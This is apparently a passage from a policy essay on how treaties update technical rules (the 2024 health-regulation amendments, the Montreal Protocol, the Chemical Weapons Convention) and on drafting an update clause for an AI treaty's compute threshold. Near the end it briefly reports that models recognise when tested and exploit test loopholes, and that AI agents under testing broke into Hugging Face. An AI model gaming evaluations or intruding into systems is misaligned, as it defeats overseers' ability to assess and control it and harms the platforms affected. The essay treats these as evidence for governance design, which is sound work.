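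The United States had started that round of reform in January 2022, under President Biden, by proposing a wide set of amendments to fix weaknesses that the COVID-19 pandemic had exposed. Other governments added their own proposals, more than 300 in all. The Assembly adopted a much smaller set by consensus on 1 June 2024. The amendments create a new alert level called a "pandemic emergency", make equity and solidarity guiding principles, and set up a committee of all the parties and a mechanism to coordinate funding. The director-general notified governments of the amendments on 19 September 2024, so they had until 19 July 2025 to reject them.

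### The American rejection and the other replies

The WHO received the American rejection on 17 July 2025, two days before the deadline. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, gave their reasons the next day in a statement published by HHS, the US health department. They said the amendments expanded the WHO's authority, used vague terms, had too little public input and could restrict scientific debate. They also said the WHO remained open to political influence, above all from China. They concluded that the amendments "risk unwarranted interference with our national sovereign right to make health policy".

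An accompanying HHS release, *The United States Rejects Amendments to International Health Regulations* (2025), went further and said the amended regulations would let the WHO order global lockdowns and travel restrictions. This is wrong, because the regulations only let the WHO recommend such measures. The director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, replied that he regretted the decision, that the amendments were clear about states' sovereignty, and that the WHO cannot mandate lockdowns (The Standard's *Trump pulls US from World Health pandemic reforms*). Reuters (2025) also reported that nothing in the amendments overrides national sovereignty, and the South Centre (2025), an intergovernmental organization of developing countries, wrote that they give the WHO no new powers.

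Kennedy and Rubio were right about the procedure, however. The United States was leaving the WHO but was still a party to the regulations, so the amendments would have bound it if it had stayed silent. By contrast, it could ignore the WHO's new Pandemic Agreement, which binds only the states that ratify it.

Ten other states also rejected the amendments, most of them for a different reason.

| Reply to the 2024 amendments | States |
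|---|---|
| Rejected, apparently on political grounds | Argentina, Israel, Italy, United States |
| Rejected until they complete domestic approval | Austria, Brazil, Canada, Czechia, Germany, Netherlands, Philippines |
| Accepted with reservations | Holy See, Switzerland |
| Asked for up to a year more to change their laws | Croatia, Cyprus, France, Hungary, Ireland, Latvia, Malta, South Africa |

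Switzerland entered a reservation on the duty to manage misinformation, which it will carry out only in line with its own law on free expression. The Holy See entered two, on the funding mechanism and the settlement of disputes.

Some of the rejections had little to do with the amendments' content. The German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)* describes them as "a historic result in global health policy". But Germany's legislature had not finished approving them by July 2025, and the country would have been bound if it had not responded, so the government had to reject a text it supported. Other governments finished in time, including the British government, which used the ten months to review the amendments' domestic effects and then accepted all of them, according to an answer published by the UK Parliament.

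Shortening the period for rejection to ten months was probably a mistake, as seven of the eleven rejecting states said they needed more time for domestic approval. An AI treaty can hardly solve this with a longer period, but it could let a government declare that its approval is pending, apply the change provisionally where its constitution allows, and give a date for its final answer. Other parties would then know whether a state opposes the change or only needs more time.

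The amendments took effect for most parties on 19 September 2025. WHO's *Update from the World Health Organization*, written after Palestine joined in December 2025, counts 184 parties under the new text, including Germany, which had withdrawn its rejection. Nine parties were still under the 2022 version and four under the 2014 version. It is unclear what a "pandemic emergency" would mean for those 13 parties, whose versions don't contain the term.

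### Why some changes pass quietly and others do not

The vaccination rule and the garbage rule passed without trouble because they adjusted something governments had already accepted. The Net-Zero Framework would have added a global charge and a fund to a treaty about pollution limits. Opponents attacked both the policy and the procedure, since treating silence as consent is much harder to defend for a payment of $380 a tonne than for a record form.

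Novelty is only part of the explanation. The oil producers would have opposed a carbon price under any procedure, and the Trump administration has objected to international rules on many subjects. Four states even rejected the 2022 change to the health regulations' deadlines. But in London, the procedure gave governments that were uneasy about the policy a respectable reason to delay it.

Tacit acceptance also concentrates conflict on the adoption vote. To block an amendment after losing that vote, an opponent has to persuade a third of the parties to object in writing, so it does better to make its threats and promises before the vote. Drafters should expect the same pressure on the first revision of an AI treaty's annexes that costs a powerful country money.

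The treaty could reduce these disputes by specifying in advance which changes can use the fast route. Lowering a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁴ operations would qualify, but a fee on large training runs would need an amendment, even if someone proposed putting it in the annex. The treaty should also fix the acceptance procedure for each kind of change, or at least require a two-thirds vote to change it. MARPOL left that choice to the final meeting, after negotiators had planned their timetable on the assumption that tacit acceptance would apply.

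### What an opt-out costs when one state can cause the disaster

An opt-out has two advantages. It allowed the United States to reject the 2024 amendments while remaining bound by the earlier health regulations, including the duty to report outbreaks. Governments also join a treaty more readily if they know they can refuse later changes.

How much an opt-out matters depends on the kind of harm the rule is meant to prevent. If a country responsible for 5% of shipping emissions opts out of a new limit, the other countries' cuts still reduce emissions, and those countries can make up the difference later with further cuts. An AI catastrophe could begin in a single country and would be impossible to make up for.

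Suppose four countries can train dangerous models. In each, the chance of a catastrophe is 1% a year without a new limit and 0.1% with it (the numbers are made up). If all four accept the limit, the total risk falls from about 4% to 0.4%. If one opts out, the total is about 1.3%, more than three times as high. Developers in the other three may then move their largest training runs to the fourth, which would move the risk there too and return the total to nearly 4%.

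Ships have to call at other countries' ports, which helps contain this problem in shipping. But an AI model can be dangerous without leaving its data center. Trade restrictions would have little effect on a country that makes its own chips and has a large market at home.

A state that opts out would still have to obey the previous threshold, which limits the damage at first. If the parties lower the threshold by a factor of three and one state refuses, its developers may use three times as much compute as developers elsewhere. After five such refusals, they may use 243 times as much. Drafters who want to keep an opt-out could therefore restrict it to reporting forms and similar details, or let it expire after a year. For the threshold, they could deny the opt-out to any state with enough computing power to train a model above the new threshold.

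## Answering sovereignty objections

A treaty that does not let powerful states opt out of a lower compute threshold can bind a government to a limit that it voted against and its legislature never saw. Officials, legislators and legal scholars object to such arrangements on grounds of sovereignty, but they mean several different things by the word. Some of their objections have good answers. Drafters can meet others only by making the annex slower to update or narrower in scope, and no safeguard resolves the remaining few.

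### What governments have said about AI and sovereignty

The United States has objected most bluntly. On 24 September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that his government totally rejected any attempt by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". Axios (2025) and the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* both quote the remark. In the United Nations transcript he also calls "so-called existential risk" an ideological fixation and prefers "the independence and sovereignty of nations" to "bureaucratic management". *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that no other country pushed back in this way and that Kratsios seemed skeptical even of voluntary compacts.

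The position has hardly changed since. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that Kratsios repeated it at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. In Shenzhen that November, Trump told Pacific leaders that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of globalist regulation" (Hürriyet Daily News, *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’*, 2026). The administration also promotes its own idea of sovereignty. In New Delhi it urged countries to build "real AI sovereignty" on American technology (New India Abroad, *U.S. rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit*). In June, Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg spoke of "innovation sovereignty", the ability to contribute to future breakthroughs (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

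China supports international governance of AI if it runs through the UN. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to oversight within a UN framework. At the Security Council, China's representative called for norms and standards "based on broad consensus". That phrase fits a consensus procedure like the Wassenaar Arrangement's better than a binding vote, although China already accepts binding votes on ozone and tacit acceptance on chemical weapons.

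In July 2026 a Chinese ambassador defined digital sovereignty as a country's right to choose AI products "without being coerced into taking sides" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Ambassador Jia Guide Delivers Remarks on “Bridging AI Divides*, 2026). The following month, Reuters saw a draft American letter warning dozens of countries that they could not join a US-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's framework. Qi and Yin (2026) called this coercion in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. China has been recruiting too. On 16 July, 29 countries signed an agreement to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization headquartered in China (Washington Examiner, *China built an AI empire for the global south*, 2026).

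Many developing countries want more international rules, provided they can help write them. Sierra Leone's foreign minister told the Security Council that a few countries and companies hold immense power over AI, and asked for a global framework to limit the harm. Pakistan's defense minister wanted developing countries to have "capacity, access, and voice". Algeria put sovereignty first among its concerns, meaning territorial integrity and control over data, and Somalia's president warned of digital colonialism. Delegations from 163 countries attended the UN's dialogue on AI governance in Geneva in July 2026, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. In its statement there, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre asked for financing and measurable progress on earlier promises.

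American officials use sovereignty to argue against international rules, while Sierra Leone and Pakistan want rules to protect their own sovereignty. The American objection applies to almost any AI treaty, and no voting rule for an annex would remove it. The other objections come from people who might accept a treaty but distrust annexes that change without ratification.

### Agreeing to a procedure is not agreeing to its results

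A government that ratifies a treaty with a fast-track clause agrees to changes that nobody has written yet. *The Legitimacy of International Governance* (Bodansky 1999) distinguishes specific consent to a particular obligation from general consent to a system that will keep producing obligations. General consent is a weaker justification than specific consent, especially once the system has moved far from what the original parties had in mind.

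Suppose a parliament ratifies an AI treaty that requires a license for training runs above 10²⁵ operations, a rule that affects a few large companies. The parties then halve the threshold every year, each time for a good technical reason. After seven years, the threshold is 7.8 × 10²² operations and the rule affects start-ups and university laboratories, which makes it far broader than anything the parliament approved.

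The usual reply is that states routinely bind themselves this way and benefit from it. Oona Hathaway (2008), in *International Delegation and State Sovereignty*, argues that critics count what a state gives up when it delegates but overlook that the state chose to delegate, often to get something it couldn't achieve alone. A state that accepts an adjustable limit on its own AI developers gets the same limit on everyone else's. This reply is good when the threshold is first halved, but it is much weaker by the seventh halving.

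The treaty can keep the results closer to what legislatures approved by limiting the total change as well as the size of each step. If the threshold could not fall below a tenth of the ratified figure without an ordinary amendment, a fourth halving would need ratification. If the treaty states both ends of the permitted range, legislatures at least know when they ratify it how far the threshold could move without their further approval.

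But the limit also makes it harder for the annex to keep up. If the compute needed for a dangerous ability falls by a factor of three a year, a tenfold range lasts about 25 months, roughly as long as the Council of Europe's AI convention took to get its first ratification. A wider range lasts longer but makes the original consent less meaningful. I doubt that any wording lets drafters avoid choosing a width.

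### An American court and the methyl bromide decisions

American critics add that a fast-track revision bypasses the Senate, which approves treaties, and Congress as a whole, which makes federal law. The leading case concerns methyl bromide, a fumigant that the Montreal Protocol required developed countries to give up by 2005, except for "critical uses" that the parties agreed to allow.

In March 2004 the parties approved 8,942 tonnes for critical uses in the United States the following year. American companies could produce or import 7,659 tonnes of this, and the remaining 1,283 had to come from existing stocks. The parties also told governments to allow new production only where stocks were insufficient. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) nevertheless authorized the full 7,659 tonnes, although the American stockpile was apparently at least as large as the country's whole allowance.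 The agency also let other users draw on the stockpile.

The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the EPA for violating the parties' decisions. Its expert expected the new production to cause more than ten deaths and more than 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers. In August 2006 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled that the decisions were not law that American courts could enforce.

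In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), Judge Randolph reasoned that if the parties' decisions under the Montreal Protocol were law, Congress had either given lawmaking power to an international body or allowed a treaty to change without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The court avoided this constitutional problem by reading the protocol as a continuing political commitment. The text supported that reading because it says only that the parties will "decide to permit" critical uses and sets no conditions. Randolph called this an "agreement to agree", which courts don't usually enforce even in contracts. The parties' behavior also supported the reading, since they met again after the EPA had issued its rule and did not object to it.

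He illustrated the point with an imaginary treaty in which the United States, Germany and France promise to save fuel. He wrote that if their representatives later agreed on a speed limit of 45 miles an hour, nobody would think they had changed American law.

The ruling is narrower than it sounds. Judge Edwards, who agreed with the result, stressed that the decisions filled gaps in the protocol rather than interpreting its words, and he left open whether an international tribunal's rulings would bind American courts. A note in the American Journal of International Law, *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2017), treats the constitutional remarks as dicta, side comments that later courts need not follow. International lawyers also questioned the ruling at the time. The Opinio Juris blog post *NRDC v. EPA* (2006) asked in its subtitle whether such decisions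 are only political commitments.

Adjustments have a firmer basis in American law than these decisions do.

| | Adjustment | Decision on critical uses |
|---|---|---|
| Example | The 1997 change that ended most use of methyl bromide by 2005 | The 2004 approval of 8,942 tonnes for the United States |
| Source in the protocol | Article 2(9), which makes adjustments binding on all parties | Article 2H(5), which lets the parties permit exemptions |
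| Treatment in the Clean Air Act | Part of the act's definition of the protocol | Not in the definition |
| Result in the 2006 case | The court did not rule on adjustments | American courts can't enforce the conditions |

When Congress wrote the Montreal Protocol into the Clean Air Act in 1990, it defined the protocol to include "adjustments adopted by the Parties thereto". Congress therefore approved the adjustment procedure in advance, so later adjustments did not bypass it entirely. But after the 1997 adjustment, Congress told the EPA to follow the methyl bromide schedule in effect on 21 October 1998 and not to impose a stricter one. If the parties had later voted for an earlier date, the protocol would have obliged the United States to phase out methyl bromide faster than this law allowed the EPA to require.

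In a law putting an AI treaty into effect, Congress would face the same choice between citing the annex as amended over time and citing it as it stood on a fixed date.

### What constitutional critics want

Curtis Bradley argued in *International Delegations, the Structural Constitution, and Non-Self-Execution* (2003) that American courts should presume that an international body's decision has no domestic effect until Congress, or an agency acting under a statute, implements it. This general rule is close to the court's result. Edward Swaine was more tolerant of such delegations in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), which Randolph cites as part of the debate. Swaine argued that they can even serve one of the Constitution's aims by dispersing power that would otherwise collect in the federal government.

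Bradley's rule is a sensible safeguard, and an AI treaty could adopt it by stating that annex changes bind states and that each state decides how to apply them to its companies. The rule protects Congress's control over domestic law but not over the country's international obligations, because the new threshold would still bind the United States. Congress could refuse to act, but then the country would be in breach. Only a vote before the change takes effect would fully answer a senator who objects to this, and that would mean ratifying again.

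The Senate has accepted less than that at least once. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved the Chemical Weapons Convention by 74 votes to 26, it attached 28 conditions, one of which covers additions to the schedules of chemicals. It gives the president three duties:

- **Notice.** The president must tell the Senate Foreign Relations Committee about a proposed addition within 10 days of the director-general sending it to the parties.
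- **A report.** The committee must receive an assessment of the effects on American industry, national security and the country's duties under the inspection rules. It is due 60 days after the proposal goes out or 30 days after the Executive Council recommends it, whichever comes first.
- **Consultation.** Before the Council acts, the president must consult the Senate on whether the United States should object.

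If the director-general forwarded the first Novichok proposal on the day he received it, 16 October 2018, the notice was due by 26 October and the report by 15 December. The Council acted on 14 January, so the senators had about a month to study the report. The condition added no time to the procedure, which makes it a good model for an AI treaty. But it only lets the Senate give its views. If the president disagrees with the senators and doesn't object within 90 days, the change will bind the country.

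The Senate was stricter about amendments to the main text, requiring an American representative to attend every Amendment Conference and vote yes or no. An amendment can bind a state that abstained and never ratified it, so forbidding abstention ensured that no amendment could bind the United States without the Senate's consent.

The resolution also declares that the Senate intends to consider agreements only as treaties if they limit American forces or weapons in a militarily significant way. Senators would probably apply this to a compute threshold that covered the Pentagon's own models. Such conditions have limits, however. Clinton (1997), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, promised to carry them out but reserved his constitutional powers over diplomacy and treaty implementation.

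### Changes that Parliament does not see

British law also has a gap. The Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 gives Parliament 21 sitting days to examine a treaty before ratification, which it defines as depositing a formal instrument or giving a similar notice. Under tacit acceptance, the government consents by staying silent, so the 21 days never begin. The act also excludes decisions that an international body makes under a treaty, unless they amend the treaty.

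Parliamentarians have complained about this. In *Parliamentary Scrutiny of Treaties* (2019), the House of Lords Constitution Committee found Parliament's powers under the act limited and flawed. The Lords committee that now examines treaties has pressed ministers to tell it about important amendments that the act doesn't cover. In December 2023, MPs debated a petition, signed by more than 100,000 people, for a parliamentary vote on whether to reject changes to the International Health Regulations. The government later accepted the 2024 changes, apparently without such a vote.

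Defenders of the system reply that a treaty doesn't change British law by itself, so Parliament can object when ministers need new legislation. That reply has been weaker since 2015, when Parliament let ministers write shipping regulations that refer to an international text as it changes over time. A new rule in a MARPOL annex can now enter British law without further legislation. The same technique would keep the rules that bind developers in line with an AI annex, but it would also remove the legislature's last regular chance to object. I think it is still worth using for a compute threshold, as long as legislators hear about a proposal early enough to influence their government's position.

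An AI treaty can help parliaments by requiring the technical body to publish each proposal, with its reasons, on the day governments receive it, so that parliaments don't depend on ministers to hear about it. The objection period also has to allow for parliamentary recesses. The British Parliament takes most of August off and sits only briefly in September before another break, so a period of 21 sitting days that begins in late July can last until late October. That is about as long as the 90 days the Chemical Weapons Convention gives governments to object.

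Giving every legislature a binding vote would go too far. Germany supported health amendments but had to reject them because its legislature had not finished approving them. With 40 parties, a fast-track revision that waited for the slowest legislature would hardly be faster than an amendment.

### When a government loses the vote

A government may also take full part in a decision and still be outvoted by foreign governments that its voters can't remove from office.

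Laurence Helfer (2008), in *Nonconsensual International Lawmaking*, treats the choice of whether to require each state's consent as a trade-off. Some states stay outside a rule that binds only those that agree to it, but if the rule binds every state, those that opposed it have more reason to disobey. Helfer finds that the trade-off disappears for some problems, where a state does best by complying even if it never agreed to the rule, but remains where a state gains by cheating.

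The kind of problem AI poses depends on what governments believe about the danger. If Chinese and American leaders both think that a model above the threshold could escape its operators and harm their own country first, each government has reason to obey even a limit it voted against. Each has reason to cheat if they think that the first country to build such a model wins. Kratsios's remark about "so-called existential risk" suggests that in 2025 the American government was closer to the second view.

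A country that is ahead also has more to lose from majority voting. In a newspaper column, *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, Mahmood (2026) argues that no agreement between unequal states has ever made the leader give up its overall advantage in a strategically critical technology. He puts American AI companies six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones and reports that some American policymakers want to extend that lead to as much as two years before negotiating. A government with this plan would not let 27 of 40 states decide how large its next model may be.

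Fair procedure helps with smaller disagreements. In *COPing with Consent*, Jutta Brunnée (2002) studied the conferences at which parties to environmental treaties make new rules, often without each state formally consenting. She argues that the authority of such rules rests largely on how states make them, including whether those affected can take part. An AI treaty could require the technical body to answer a losing government's arguments in writing, and could let that government request one repeat vote within 60 days. This would take little time and might catch mistakes.

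No procedure will make a major power accept being outvoted on something it considers vital. In most treaties, the final safeguard is the right to leave. In an AI treaty, that right is also the greatest danger, because the state that leaves may be the one whose next model the others fear. For this reason, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which would put the United States and China on a two-member council, makes withdrawal slow and difficult. But making it harder to leave weakens the argument that an outvoted state has consented by staying.

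### Rules written in Washington and Beijing

Giving the United States and China a veto would remove their fear of being outvoted, but it would confirm many other governments' suspicion that the two countries could write the rules between themselves. They already have most of the world's advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capability, according to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026).

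One reply is that these governments would have even less influence without a treaty. *The Decay of Consent* (Krisch 2014) found that formal international law still depends largely on consent. When states want faster action on shared problems, they often bypass it through informal groups or decisions by the most powerful governments. AI already fits this pattern. Indonesia and Brazil had no vote on the American chip export rule of November 2026, which affects them both. A treaty that gave them one vote in 40 would be an improvement, but that argument is unlikely to persuade a government that remembers outsiders writing earlier rules for it.

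The Montreal Protocol's double majority would give smaller states more influence. If the United States and China formed one group in a treaty with 40 parties, a change would also need support from at least 20 of the other 38, so the smaller states could block a deal between the two powers. Their influence would mostly be limited to blocking changes, because they still could not force either power to accept a stricter limit.

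Their votes might not be independent either. The United States threatened tariffs during the shipping dispute, and its draft letter on AI would make countries choose a side. If 20 of the 38 depended on American chips and voted as Washington asked, the other 18 could not block anything, and the United States would in practice control the smaller states' majority. A secret ballot would make this pressure harder to apply, but it would also keep legislatures from learning how their own governments voted.

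Tacit acceptance is especially doubtful for countries with few experts. A ministry without AI staff may stay silent because nobody there has understood the proposal. Algeria's foreign minister told the Security Council that only 10 of the African Union's 55 members had adopted the necessary rules on information technology, and that the continent had about 1% of the world's capacity to store and process data.

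A treaty could therefore require a minimum number of replies, for example from 20 of the 40 parties, before silence from the rest counts as agreement. It could also pay for a shared team of advisers who work for the smaller states and not for the technical body. The delegations that asked for capacity and financing in Geneva would probably value this more than a formal right to object. The advisers would help them judge a threshold, but they would still depend on other countries for chips and models.

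### "Technical" changes that grow into policy

Governments accept fast-track revisions partly because the changes are supposed to be technical. Critics expect "technical" to be interpreted too broadly, much as Kennedy and Rubio feared that vague terms in the health regulations would be.

The critics have a point, because setting even a precise numerical threshold involves a political choice. Suppose the technical body estimates that a model trained with 10²⁵ operations has a 1 in 20 chance of being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, and that at 10²⁴ operations the chance is 1 in 200. Experts can produce and defend those estimates, but they have no special authority to say which risk is acceptable or how much medical research a country should give up to avoid it. Bodansky makes the same point about environmental law, where expertise can justify answers to technical questions but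 many decisions also involve values.

The treaty can have experts make the estimates and leave the choice to governments. If it also had a closed list of what the annex may contain, the parties wouldn't have to argue about what "technical" means at each update.

Some proposals will still be hard to classify. The Chemical Weapons Convention handles these quite well. If a party objects to a change, the conference decides by a two-thirds vote both whether to adopt it and whether it qualifies for the easier procedure. But this lets the majority that wants a change declare it technical. A government that fears a hostile majority will want an outside court to decide, and the United States and China would probably not accept one.

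Drafters could instead let a minority, say 10 of the 40 parties, move any proposal to the slower route. That would reassure the critics, but it would also make it easy for opponents to delay a safety measure without saying that they oppose safety. The argument over acceptance procedure had the same effect in the shipping dispute. A minority with this power should have to give written reasons, and should not be able to use it against changes within the range that legislatures ratified.

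### Revisions that loosen the limits

A fast-track revision can remove protections as easily as it can add burdens, though most sovereignty arguments are about added burdens. A legislature may have ratified the treaty for those protections. If the parties vote to raise a licensing threshold from 10²⁵ operations to 10²⁶, a state that opposed the change can keep the old limit at home but cannot stop its neighbors from training models with up to ten times as many operations without a license. It may have given up a national AI program in return for their promise not to do so.

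Existing safeguards tend to overlook proposals to loosen controls. The Senate's condition on the chemical schedules covers only additions, so it does not require a president to notify the committee when another government proposes removing a nerve agent. American senators evidently worried more about new burdens on the chemical industry than about lost protection. For AI, legislatures should receive at least as much notice of a proposal to raise a threshold as of one to lower it. A longer objection period for proposals to raise a threshold would do little harm, because they are rarely urgent.

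A stricter voting rule for loosening limits is the obvious next step, but it would also constrain sovereignty. If 27 of 40 parties could lower a threshold but 30 had to agree to raise it again, 11 could keep a mistaken limit in place against the wishes of the other 29. Governments that remember how long it took to correct the Wassenaar Arrangement's rule on hacking tools might therefore refuse to lower the threshold at all.

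Letting urgent reductions expire unless the parties confirm them would make that risk easier to accept. A government could then agree to a lower threshold on thin evidence, because it would not need 29 other votes to restore the old one. If the evidence later proved right, though, the parties would have to win 27 votes again before the deadline, and one powerful country's companies would have had several months to lobby against confirmation.

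## Writing and timing an update clause for an AI annex

A temporary reduction works only if governments make the permanent decision before it expires. An update clause therefore needs a deadline for every step, and the total time allowed has to be short relative to how fast AI methods improve.

### A model clause

The clause below is for a treaty that has 40 parties and requires a license for training runs above 10²⁵ operations. The numbers are illustrative.

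> (1) Any party may propose a change to the annex. The technical body tests current models every three months. If a listed capability appears at half the compute threshold or less, it must propose a lower threshold within 14 days. (2) A proposal must contain the new number, the calculation behind it, and test results that laboratories in two countries have reproduced. The technical body publishes it the same day, leaving out only details that would help someone cause harm. (3) A panel of twelve experts publishes its opinion within 30 days. If the opinion is late, the proposal goes ahead without it. (4) The parties then have 60 days to vote in writing. A change needs two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of the parties that host the largest developers and a majority of the others. At least 20 parties must vote. Raising the threshold, or adopting a counting rule with the same effect,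 needs 30 votes and the same two majorities. (5) The change binds every party 30 days after the vote closes. Within that time, developers must declare any model or unfinished training run above the new threshold. (6) A single change may not more than double the threshold or cut it to less than a tenth. The threshold must stay between 10²³ and 10²⁶ operations. (7) This procedure cannot change the definition of harm, the list of capabilities, the powers of inspectors, any payment, or this clause. Replacing compute with another metric needs 30 votes and the two majorities in (4). (8) If a laboratory withdraws a result that supported a change, the parties vote within 60 days on restoring the old number, by the two-thirds rule in (4). The change stays in force until they decide.

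From the proposal until the change binds the parties, the clause allows:

30 days (opinion) + 60 days (vote) + 30 days (notice) = 120 days

The technical body has a duty to propose changes because governments often wait. The OPCW's staff could not propose a listing, and no government proposed one for 226 days after the Salisbury attack. The European Commission decides when to update the AI Act's threshold, and it has not yet done so. Some governments will dislike letting an international staff propose changes, but only governments will vote on them.

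Requiring laboratories in two countries makes it harder for one government to invent a case against a rival's developer. Tests are better at showing that a capability exists than that it doesn't. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that models more often recognize when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous capability could go undetected. This weakens Righetti's point that it is reassuring when a model fails a test, and is one reason to require more votes for raising the threshold than for lowering it.

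A written vote avoids the wait for an annual conference, which caused most of the delay after Russia objected to the Novichok listing. Treating silence as consent would be about as quick, but it would count a ministry that hadn't understood the proposal as a supporter. Legislatures get 90 days between publication and the end of the vote to question their governments. The clause's main weakness is that the double majority would give the United States and China a veto each if they alone formed the first group.

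The clause has no opt-out because one country's developers could cause the disaster alone. Its lower limit is 10²³ operations, which is roughly where a compute threshold stops working anyway. A cluster of 16 H100 chips, which Scher and colleagues would leave unmonitored, can perform that many in 73 days. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors must monitor a growing amount of compute, or a large amount from the start. If the threshold fell to the lower limit, the treaty would need another metric or much stricter control of chips.

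Item 8 makes it easier to undo a mistake than to loosen a sound limit. The faulty change stays in force until the vote, much as the EU's annulled rules on sea patrols did until new ones replaced them. A developer might still press a laboratory to withdraw an inconvenient result, so the laboratory should have to publish its reasons and data.

### Two existing panels that could assess the evidence

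Two international groups of experts already assess AI, and drafters might hope to use one of them instead of creating a panel.

The UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its 40 members in February 2026. Under the Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel synthesizes and analyzes existing research in an annual report and shorter thematic briefs. It may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it cannot cover military AI. The panel's *FAQ* adds that it will not set rules or enforce standards. Its mandate therefore doesn't provide for running new tests, recommending a threshold or assessing a model that an army has trained.

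The panel's future is also uncertain. Its members serve three-year terms, and the General Assembly may decide in 2027 whether the panel's terms of reference continue. The United States opposes the panel, although two of its members are American. Euronews (2026) quotes the American representative, Lauren Lovelace, calling it "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence".

The panel can work fairly fast. Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) reports. The panel published its first thematic brief, on this incident, on 21 September, less than two months after the end of July. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026*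 (2026), the brief separates what the incident shows from what more capable agents might do later. An assessor of thresholds would need to make the same distinction. But the brief was an unedited advance version about a known event, and the model clause allows only 30 days.

The International AI Safety Report grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England. It concentrates on risks from the most capable general-purpose systems, so its subject is closer to the annex's. It makes no policy recommendations either. Its two editions came out in January 2025 and February 2026. Over 30 countries and international organizations nominated experts to advise its authors. Bengio and colleagues list China among these countries, but not the United States. Bengio chairs this report and co-chairs the UN panel, so neither could give a fully independent second opinion on the other.

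A treaty therefore needs its own panel, with access to secret test results and permission to say whether a proposed number fits the evidence. The parties should pay for it through compulsory dues, because an assessor whose opinion can affect a company's license shouldn't depend on that company's money. The UN panel relies on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, and the resolution invites the private sector to contribute.

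The existing groups could still help without exceeding their mandates. If either reported that a listed capability had appeared below the threshold, the treaty could require the technical body to test the claim within 30 days. That would be a useful check if the technical body were reluctant to look. But it couldn't replace regular testing, because the UN panel's next annual report is not due until May 2027, according to the panel's *Preliminary Report* page. The report itself calls evaluation methods underdeveloped and the institutions for independent assessment "embryonic" (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

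### How fast the compute needed for a capability falls

The cost of a delay depends on how quickly developers learn to produce the same capability with less compute. If the compute needed halves every *d* months, then after *t* months it has fallen by this factor:

reduction = 2^(*t*/*d*)

In 2024 Anson Ho and others estimated that *d* was about 8 months. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the same estimate as a factor of 2.83 a year, which other authors round to three. The Novichok listing took 600 days, or 19.7 months, so the formula gives 2^(19.7/8), or about 5.5.

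Ho now thinks progress is much faster. The 2024 estimate covered only pretraining. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he accounts for every stage of training and guesses that the compute needed falls tenfold a year. That makes *d* about 3.6 months and the reduction over 600 days about 44-fold. His 80% range is twofold to fiftyfold a year.

Other estimates differ because they use different evidence. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates 3.5-fold a year from the length of tasks that models can complete. It includes gains from after pretraining but estimates the effect of compute from only two families of models. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* finds the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute so far, then averages the trends using subjective weights.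 Its median trend is much slower, at 16-fold a year.

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | *d* in months | Reduction in 600 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of Ho's 2026 range | 2 | 12 | 3.1 |
| Ho and others, 2024 | 2.83 | 8 | 5.5 |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 | 6.6 | 7.8 |
| Ho's best guess, 2026 | 10 | 3.6 | 44 |
| High end of Ho's 2026 range | 50 | 2.1 | About 620 |
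| MIRI's weighted average | 60 | 2.0 | About 830 |

The data behind these estimates are poor because developers often don't publish their training compute. In an extreme example from Ho, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the compute. Projecting that single comparison over a year gives an implausible 244-million-fold improvement in compute efficiency.

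The annex's counting rule also affects *d*. Some of the measured progress comes from distillation, in which a small model learns from a large one's outputs. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the small model's training. If the annex counted the large model's training too, that saving would disappear, and the compute needed would appear to fall more slowly.

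A treaty might slow the real progress as well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the measured gains from 2017 to 2023 to two changes in method whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. If so, a limit on large runs would also hold back the efficiency gains that make the limit obsolete. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers extrapolated to 10²³ operations from experiments of at most 10¹⁸. A drafter should plan for a *d* of about 3.6 months and treat 8 months as the slow case.

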